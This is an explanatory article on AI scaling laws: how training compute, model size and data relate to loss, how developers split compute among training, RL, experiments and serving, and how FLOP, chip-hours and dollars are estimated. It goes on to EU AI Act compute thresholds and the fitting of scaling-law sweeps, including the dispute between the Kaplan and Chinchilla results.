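# Scaling laws for AI training compute, and how AI developers divide their compute

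## Training compute, model quality and the uses of compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates an AI model's performance to the computation used to train it, the model's size or the amount of training data. To plan a large model, developers train a set of small ones, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the performance of a model trained with far more computation. Outsiders use scaling laws to forecast how fast AI will improve as budgets grow. For this, they also need to know how a developer divides its compute (its specialised chips and the time they run) between training new models and other uses.

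### Language models, tokens and loss

Most research on scaling concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Chinchilla, a 2022 model often discussed in this literature, has 70 billion of them. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The number of these active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

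Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. Researchers average this over a large body of text the model has not seen, and a lower loss means better predictions.

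The average loss cannot fall to zero because text is not fully predictable. Nobody could be sure, for example, which word follows "my sister's name is". *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) represents this minimum loss as a constant, E, which should correspond to the inherent randomness of natural text. A larger model or more data could in principle remove any loss above E.

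### Pre-training, post-training and serving

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes a very large amount of text (1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla). After each batch, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Chinchilla used about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

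Post-training covers everything after that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a typical sequence. The team collected thousands of example answers with readable, conversational reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Next, the team had the model generate answers, kept the good ones, and trained on them along with non-reasoning material such as general writing. Finally, it ran a second round of RL to make the model more helpful and harmless and to improve its reasoning further.

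Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and serving is inference for outside users, whether or not they pay. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. Training and inference overlap as categories of a developer's compute, because every answer the model produces during RL (a rollout) is inference done for training.

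### What a power law implies

Two quantities follow a power law when multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In the simplest version for compute C, avoidable loss = k × C^(−a), where researchers estimate the constants k and a from experiments.

In an invented example, a model has an avoidable loss of 1.00, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the avoidable loss that remains (so a is about 0.097). The avoidable loss falls to 0.80 with 10 times the original compute, 0.64 with 100 times and 0.51 with 1,000 times, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller absolute gain. Equal absolute gains therefore require increasingly large multiples of compute. Reducing the avoidable loss from 1.00 to 0.80 takes 10 times the compute, going from 0.80 to 0.60 multiplies it by roughly another 19, and going from 0.60 to 0.40 by another 66. The whole reduction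 from 1.00 to 0.40 takes nearly 13,000 times the original compute.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) describes three regions as the training dataset grows. With very small datasets, models do little better than guess. Error then follows a power law until irreducible error dominates and more data stops helping. Hestness and colleagues saw this last region only in toy problems.

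### A short history

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four fields error fell as a power law. Better model designs shifted the curves down without changing their slopes, which were shallower than theory had predicted. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then found that the loss of language models falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. By their fit, each tenfold rise in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Developers largely followed this advice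 until Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times the data, did better across a wide range of tests and needed much less compute to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later disputed the confidence intervals on one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three fits.

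Until late 2024, scaling mostly meant pre-training. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its accuracy on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both for RL training and for reasoning on each question. o1 solved 74% of the exam with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% with a learned scorer choosing among 1,000 attempts. *How well does RL scale* estimates that RL added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while in its example their chains of reasoning were around 30 times longer, which multiplies the cost of every answer. RL budgets then grew quickly. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributed the major recent gains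 in capability to increased RL compute, though pre-training was still improving.

### One pool of chips, many uses

A developer's chips now have at least seven kinds of work to do:

- Final training runs, meaning the run or chain of runs that produces a released model, post-training included.
- Experiments: trials of new ideas, the small runs behind scaling laws, models that the developer never releases, and rehearsals for the final run, often known as "derisking runs" according to the research group Epoch AI.
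- Synthetic data, where existing models write text, problems or worked solutions for later models to train on.
- Rollouts and rewards for RL. These occur inside final runs and inside experiments, so it is easy to count them twice.
- Evaluation, which tests the abilities and the safety of a model during training and after it.
- Serving.
- Agents that do research, such as models that write code for the developer's own staff, launch experiments and watch over training runs.

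The last item was negligible until recently. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents in mid-August 2026, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

These uses compete for the same compute. Anthropic's share prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reports that customer demand exceeds what is available, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most capable class of model, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and RL on other models took up about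 85% of the freed chips. This suggests that researchers have other work waiting whenever chips come free, though the evidence covers only one week of RL work at one company.

### Why a forecast needs both the returns and the division

Suppose a developer used 100 units of compute on its last model, including 1 on RL, which is about the proportion in the first reasoning models, and now has another 100. Putting them all into pre-training would roughly double the pre-training budget and, under the invented power law above, reduce the avoidable loss by 6 or 7%. Putting them into RL would multiply the RL budget by about a hundred. Putting them into serving would not improve the model, although users might get longer reasoning from it. Experiments are harder to value because they may or may not turn up a method that makes every later run more efficient.

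So a forecaster who knows only that the compute budget doubled can predict little. Knowing how the budget is divided helps only with an estimate of what each use returns. The division also affects how long a trend can last. A developer can increase RL compute a hundredfold only once, while RL is a small share of the total. After RL becomes a large share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total, which Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* put at around fourfold a year.

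Growth in total spending is a poor proxy for growth in final runs for the same reason. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to the final runs of released models. A company could make its largest run several times larger without increasing its budget by running fewer experiments.

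### FLOP, chip-hours and dollars

Writers on compute move between three measures, often without saying so. FLOP count arithmetic, and they are what a scaling law for compute takes as its input. Chip-hours count how long chips were occupied. Dollars count what somebody paid. Denain and Wu convert between them as follows:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

dollars = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

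Most of the difficulty in converting FLOP to chip-hours and dollars comes from utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves in useful arithmetic. Nvidia's H800 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, Chinchilla's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP would need about 650,000 H800-hours, or $1.3 million at $2 an hour. At 10%, they would need 1.6 million hours and cost $3.2 million. This gap is realistic, since Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and much less for RL, where most of the work is inference (5 to 20% in their main text, 1 to 10% in their appendix).

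An activity's share of spending can differ from its share of FLOP because utilisation varies. Experiments usually run at lower utilisation than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a developer spends equal sums on the two, and utilisation is 15% for experiments and 30% for final runs, experiments account for half of the spending but a third of the FLOP.

Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure, because chips differ in computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google's TPU chips shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom rose by about 65% while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Analysts therefore often convert a fleet into the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its capacity. Multiplying that number by hours of use gives the amount of work done. Electrical power is a rougher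 guide to capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in the two years to the end of 2025, a little over ninefold, and estimates that its capacity in H100-equivalents grew about 17-fold.

The cost of compute depends on the contract as well as the chip. Denain and Wu allow for $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and Anthropic warns in its filing, as Tom's Hardware reports, that capacity bought at short notice typically costs more per unit. The figure of $600 a day for OpenAI's median researcher is based on list prices. It is what a customer would have paid for the same tokens, which is probably well above what it cost OpenAI to produce them.

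## Counting the compute in a training run

Many developers do not publish how many FLOP a training run took, so outsiders estimate it. They can count the arithmetic the model requires for each token, or calculate how much arithmetic the chips could have done during the run. When a developer has released enough information for both methods, outsiders can check one estimate against the other.

### Counting from the architecture

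Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Processing a token uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass, which runs from the input to the prediction, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have altered the loss. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of about the same size: one for the parameters of that layer, and one to carry the calculation back to the layer before. That adds about 4 FLOP per parameter, making 6 in all. Kaplan and colleagues used this count, and it is now standard:

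training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens processed. For Chinchilla, 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% above the figure of 5.76 × 10²³.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. One of the example models in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

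A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. N therefore counts only the parameters used for each token, which are far fewer than the advertised total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Setting N to the total would overstate its training compute 18-fold.

The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. The compute attention needs per token grows with the length of the text and does not depend directly on the number of parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention increases the total by a fraction of roughly context length ÷ (12 × model width), where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. They mostly trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, so they could ignore it. *Format-Aware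 Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) works through a more typical case, an 8-billion-parameter model reading 8,192 tokens at a time. The parameters account for 45 billion FLOP per token, and attention adds 12.9 billion, or 29%. With texts of 131,072 tokens, attention in the same model would use 4.6 times as much compute as everything else.

That 29% is partly due to a counting convention. It includes every pair of tokens in the text, but each token attends only to earlier ones, so only about half of the pairs are needed. Counting only those would reduce the figure to 14%. Attention's share can also be smaller in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-training run where attention was about 2% of the arithmetic and tokens could attend only to others in the same document.

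### Counting from the hardware

The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Developers often disclose the number of chips and the training time, or their product in chip-hours, and manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed. Readers can misread the published speed. Nvidia's headline figure for its GB200 system applies to sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero, and is twice the figure for ordinary dense matrices.

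Utilisation is usually a guess. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs, but the Beam team reached only 21% when training ran smoothly, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion FLOP per second on each H100 chip when training DeepSeek-V3, or 37% of the 16-bit peak. Those tests forced an even spread of tokens across the experts, which probably raised the figure.

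The compute estimate depends heavily on the guessed utilisation. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation over 370,000 H100-hours and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the Beam team's 18%, the same hours would give 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Utilisation normally covers only the arithmetic that the model requires. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The recalculation keeps the chips busy, but the Beam team leaves it out of its utilisation figure.

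### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the inputs for both methods: 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens, and 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours of pre-training.

- From the architecture, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- From the hardware, 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed.

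Dividing the first count by the second gives a utilisation of about 35%. Some utilisation figure will always reconcile the two counts, so the test is whether that figure is plausible, and 35% is. Using 671 billion parameters instead of 37 billion would give 628%, which is impossible.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that training took about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the rule of six. This higher figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the implied utilisation to 39%, which matches the 38.9% they measured. They also report 43.7% for the same training, counting attention over all pairs of tokens. So 35%, 39% and 44% are all defensible, and a forecaster who uses one of them should count FLOP the same way.

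The chip-hour total may also leave out time lost to interruptions. The technical report gives 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million, so the total looks like a measured rate multiplied by the number of tokens. The lost time is probably small, since the team reports that it never had to roll the run back.

### Which peak speed to use

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. The H800's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, and its 8-bit peak is about twice that. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8 bits. Its utilisation halves to about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak, although the chips did the same arithmetic in the same time. Neither peak is an exact baseline, because DeepSeek kept attention and several other operations at higher precision.

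Combining a utilisation figure from one convention with a peak from the other gives a wrong compute estimate. For DeepSeek-V3, using 35% with the 8-bit peak would give 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct figure. Sources also disagree about the peak. For 8-bit training, Denain and Wu use 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only about one and a half times the 16-bit figure. Utilisation can even exceed 100% when 4-bit training is measured against a 16-bit peak, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out.

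### Counting reinforcement learning

In RL, the model first generates rollouts (inference) and then learns from them (training). *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token used in an update. Many developers also run the rollouts through a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before RL, to keep the new model from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another forward pass for this, so a token that goes through all three steps takes 10 FLOP per parameter.

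If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 generates a trillion tokens of rollouts and learns from all of them, this takes 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. If the developer discards three quarters of the rollouts immediately after generating them, the total falls to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of which is generation. An estimate based only on the tokens the model learned from would omit most of the generation compute.

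The same omission can be easy to miss in figures that software reports. VERL, a tool for running RL, reports utilisation for the updates alone. *Planner-R1* (2025) derives its compute totals from that figure and states that they exclude the rollouts and the reference model, which together may well use about as much compute as the updates.

RL also uses chips less efficiently. During training, the whole text is already available, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Each generated token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must read the parameters from memory again for every new token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that generation does about 1 FLOP per byte read, because each 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes and contributes 2 FLOP. An H100 could do about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so it would reach about 0.3% of its peak when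 generating a single answer.

Developers get around this by generating many answers at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. The benefit is limited because each answer needs its own stored record of the preceding text, which the chip must also read. Zhao and colleagues give this as one reason memory limits the speed of generation. Chips that perform the updates may also sit idle waiting for finished rollouts.

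Low utilisation makes RL's share of chip-hours larger than its share of FLOP. The hypothetical run of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 300,000 H800-hours at 35% utilisation and just over a million at 10%. At 10% utilisation, RL would use 11% as many FLOP as pre-training but 39% as many chip-hours.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplying by an hourly price. Their 15–35% range for pre-training utilisation is lower than Epoch AI's usual range because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. They treat the ends of their utilisation and price ranges as 10th and 90th percentiles and run 50,000 random draws. Each draw applies the same utilisation and price to every model, which is cautious because errors then cannot cancel out between models.

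An outsider who knew only that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would estimate its cost at between $4.0 million (assuming 35% utilization and $1.50 per GPU-hour) and $18.5 million (assuming 15% and $3.00). DeepSeek's own figure for pre-training is $5.3 million, but it assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and is not a record of what the company paid.

The more serious mistake is to read such a figure as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) breaks down about 53,000 chip-hours by stage and notes that the total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the inference used for translation. The gap between the cost of the final run and the cost of development can be very large. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) put their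 final run at under $450,000 and total development, including staff and outside experts, at about $40 million. Neither figure covers the original training of the Qwen model they started from.

### What the European Union counts

The stages to count depend on the purpose of the estimate, and in the European Union the choice has legal consequences. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

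The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they set out how it will apply the law. Under them, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, with some exceptions. The example below uses an invented developer to show how much these exceptions matter.

| Use of compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | Counts towards the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | Yes |
| RL rollouts and updates | 1.0 | Yes |
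| Private synthetic data, kept for training | 0.2 | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, filtered out | 1.3 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 | No |
| Evaluation | 0.2 | No |
| Failed experiments | 15.0 | No |

Pre-training and RL alone come to 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. The Commission's rule gives 10.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the threshold, because it also counts the compute used for data that was filtered out. All the compute the developer used comes to 26 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines do not mention RL rollouts by name, but the broad rule seems to cover them.

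If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute used for all 100 counts, but compute spent on a data-generation experiment that fails entirely does not. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, as is compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. A small model can therefore learn from a parent trained with a very large amount of compute and still stay under the threshold.

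Providers may estimate compute from the model's architecture or from the hardware. They must count operations the same way at every numerical precision, and their estimates should be accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true count is 11.7 × 10²⁴. Outsiders' estimates are seldom that accurate. Epoch AI, for example, labels its estimates "confident" when it considers them accurate to within a factor of three.

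The guidelines' own formula multiplies 6 by the total number of parameters and the number of tokens. The Commission offers it only for some dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token). For DeepSeek-V3, which is not dense, the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold, although pre-training took only about a third of the threshold. A footnote lets providers ignore attention if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the context length. Kaplan and colleagues' condition used the model's width, which is far smaller than its number of parameters. Any model with billions of parameters meets the Commission's condition, including the 8-billion-parameter model above at 131,072 tokens, where attention accounts for most of the compute.

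Compute that users consume after release does not count toward the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on training compute and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference, so a developer can let a model reason for longer on each question without moving it closer to 10²⁵.

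## Running small experiments and fitting a scaling law

Once a developer can count FLOP, it can measure how loss falls as FLOP increase. Developers usually do this with a sweep, a set of dozens or hundreds of small training runs that use the same design and dataset but differ in model size and training length.

### Choosing budgets and model sizes

A sweep covers a range of compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine in one analysis, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues had much less compute for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They used twelve budgets, each double the last, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

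At each budget, the developer trains models of several sizes. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, a model's size determines how many tokens it trains on, and a larger model trains on fewer. The table gives an example for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP. The losses are illustrative and come from a published scaling law, not from real runs.

| Parameters | Tokens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 83 billion | 2.65 |
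| 400 million | 42 billion | 2.58 |
| 800 million | 21 billion | 2.55 |
| 1.6 billion | 10 billion | 2.57 |
| 3.2 billion | 5 billion | 2.64 |

The smallest model has too few parameters to make good use of its data, and the largest is trained on too little text. A parabola through the three lowest losses, plotted against the logarithm of model size, has its minimum at about 850 million parameters. The developer needs to test sizes on both sides of the minimum, because otherwise its location is only a guess.

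The loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Doubling or halving the model's size from 800 million parameters raises the loss by only 0.02 or 0.03, so a small error in how some of the models were trained can move the apparent minimum a long way.

### Tuning each size

The learning rate and the batch size cause most of the problems. The learning rate controls how far training shifts the parameters after each batch of text, and the batch size is the number of tokens in a batch. Training also usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the smallest runs of Porian and colleagues, shortening the warm-up and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5, which is far more than the differences in the table. The same changes made little difference in the larger runs.

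Tuning every model separately would take a lot of compute, so Porian and colleagues tried many settings on models of 5 to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the best learning rate and batch size at each size, and used these laws to choose settings for larger models. They checked the result on a model of 901 million parameters. The tuning took 2.04 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the 1.54 × 10²⁰ they used for a sweep, although they later concluded that smaller models would have given similar settings with a fourteenth of the compute. DeepSeek had earlier fitted similar laws. The two sets roughly agree on batch size, but their learning rates differ by a factor of two to three, so it seems risky to use a law fitted on another developer's setup.

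In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the most thorough recent study of tuning, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each scale, they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

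Larger models need less careful tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This helps developers, because the models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip.

An earlier survey found that scaling laws based on models under 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor tuning, but their test model was only about eight times the size of the largest model in their fit, and they warn that small errors compound over longer extrapolations.

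### Recording the final loss

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A loss recorded halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues gave each run its own learning-rate schedule, and found that performance was noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

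Using a separate learning-rate schedule for each token count requires separate runs, which roughly doubled the compute Porian and colleagues needed for a sweep. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses less compute. The researchers train each model in one long run at a constant learning rate and branch off a short cooldown at every token count they want to measure.

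The decay matters much more for predicting loss than for predicting how fast model size should grow. Porian and colleagues found the right growth rate for model size without any decay, but in the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, adding decay cut the squared error in predicting the test model's loss by 98%.

### Three ways to fit the results

Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their runs with three methods. Each gives an estimate of the exponent *a* in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size for a compute budget C.

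The training-curve method uses the loss throughout each run. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained every model size for four different lengths and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Fitting a power law to the sizes of those models as a function of compute gave an exponent of 0.50.

The equal-compute method, often called IsoFLOP, uses only final losses. It fits a parabola at each of the nine budgets, as in the example above, and then fits a power law through the nine minima. The exponent was 0.49.

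The formula method fits all the final losses at once:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, E is the minimum possible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of the terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.34, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts A/N^α by 21%.

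For a fixed compute budget C, the best model size is the N that minimizes the loss L after substituting C/(6N) for D. This N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so model size and data should grow in equal proportion if α and β are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.46 this way.

Fitting the formula means searching for the five numbers that bring predicted losses closest to measured ones. The search compares the logarithms of the losses using a penalty called the Huber loss, which limits the influence of a few bad runs. Because the search can get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The formula method is the most useful of the three for forecasting, since it predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of data, but it is also the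 easiest to get wrong.

### Testing the fit on a larger run

A curve that closely fits its data can still predict badly, so developers leave the runs that used the most compute out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts their results. Porian and colleagues trained their 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about three times the largest compute budget in their sweep, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) uses three held-back runs with twice the compute of the largest runs in the fit.

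These tests extend only slightly beyond the sweep, whereas forecasters often extrapolate a hundredfold or more. Chinchilla was a much larger extrapolation, using about 190 times the largest equal-compute budget. It outperformed Gopher, which showed that the advice on model size was good. But it was a weaker test of the curve, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale and none between there and the sweep.

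### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.5. The gap between their predictions widens the further they are extrapolated. With 1,000 times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times as large trained on 6.5 times the data, while an exponent of 0.5 implies a model 32 times as large trained on 32 times the data.

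Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule because the earlier team had used the same one for every run. Porian and colleagues tested this by recreating the 2020 setup and correcting one thing at a time, using two datasets and more than 900 training runs.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup, recreated | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
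| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The recreated exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their result for batch size. Their unadjusted figure was 0.88.

The largest correction comes from counting the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 team left this layer out of both model size and compute. In the recreated setup, the omission understated the count by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. This raises the apparent exponent because small models are undercounted more than large ones. For example, if the best size really grows 10-fold when compute grows 100-fold, the true exponent is 0.5. If the count understates both size and compute tenfold at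 the small end and is correct at the large end, size appears to grow 100-fold while compute grows 1,000-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.67.

Kaplan and colleagues' long warm-up also made data look more valuable at small budgets than it was. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. A 5-million-parameter model needs only 100 million tokens in total at 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio Chinchilla used. The smallest models therefore had to train for far too long to get through the warm-up.

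Most of the 2020 runs also used batches of about half a million tokens, so small models trained for their optimal length received only a few hundred updates. Correcting this closed most of the remaining gap. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed that mismatch as the explanation. When extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, which is more than 20,000 times the largest budget in the sweep, the tuned law predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

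Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of this answer almost entirely by calculation. They took the formula from 2022, removed the embedding parameters (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) and simulated models in the 2020 size range. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published values they put into the formula. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embedding parameters.

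Pearce and Song conclude that counting was the main cause. That is true for the adjusted figure of 0.73, but in experiments by Porian and colleagues, counting explains less than half of the gap between the unadjusted exponent and 0.5. The embedding and last layer are a negligible share of the total in very large models, so these errors distort the result only when the sweep consists of small models.

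### Two sets of parameters for one formula

The formula method had a separate problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI re-fitted the formula to the 2022 runs. DeepMind had not released the raw measurements, so the team recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. They left out five runs that used very little data for the size of the model. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) still relies on the same recovered points.

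| Parameter | Original fit | Re-fit | Standard error of re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for model size, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

In the original fit, Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. A lead author later confirmed this. The re-fitted exponent of 0.51 agrees with the other two methods, so the correction strengthened the 2022 paper's main conclusion.

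The main text of that paper also rounds β to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded values in the table are better for using the formula.

The two sets of parameters give nearly identical predictions within the range of the sweep and then drift apart:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss, original fit | Loss, re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
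| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.79 | 1.88 |

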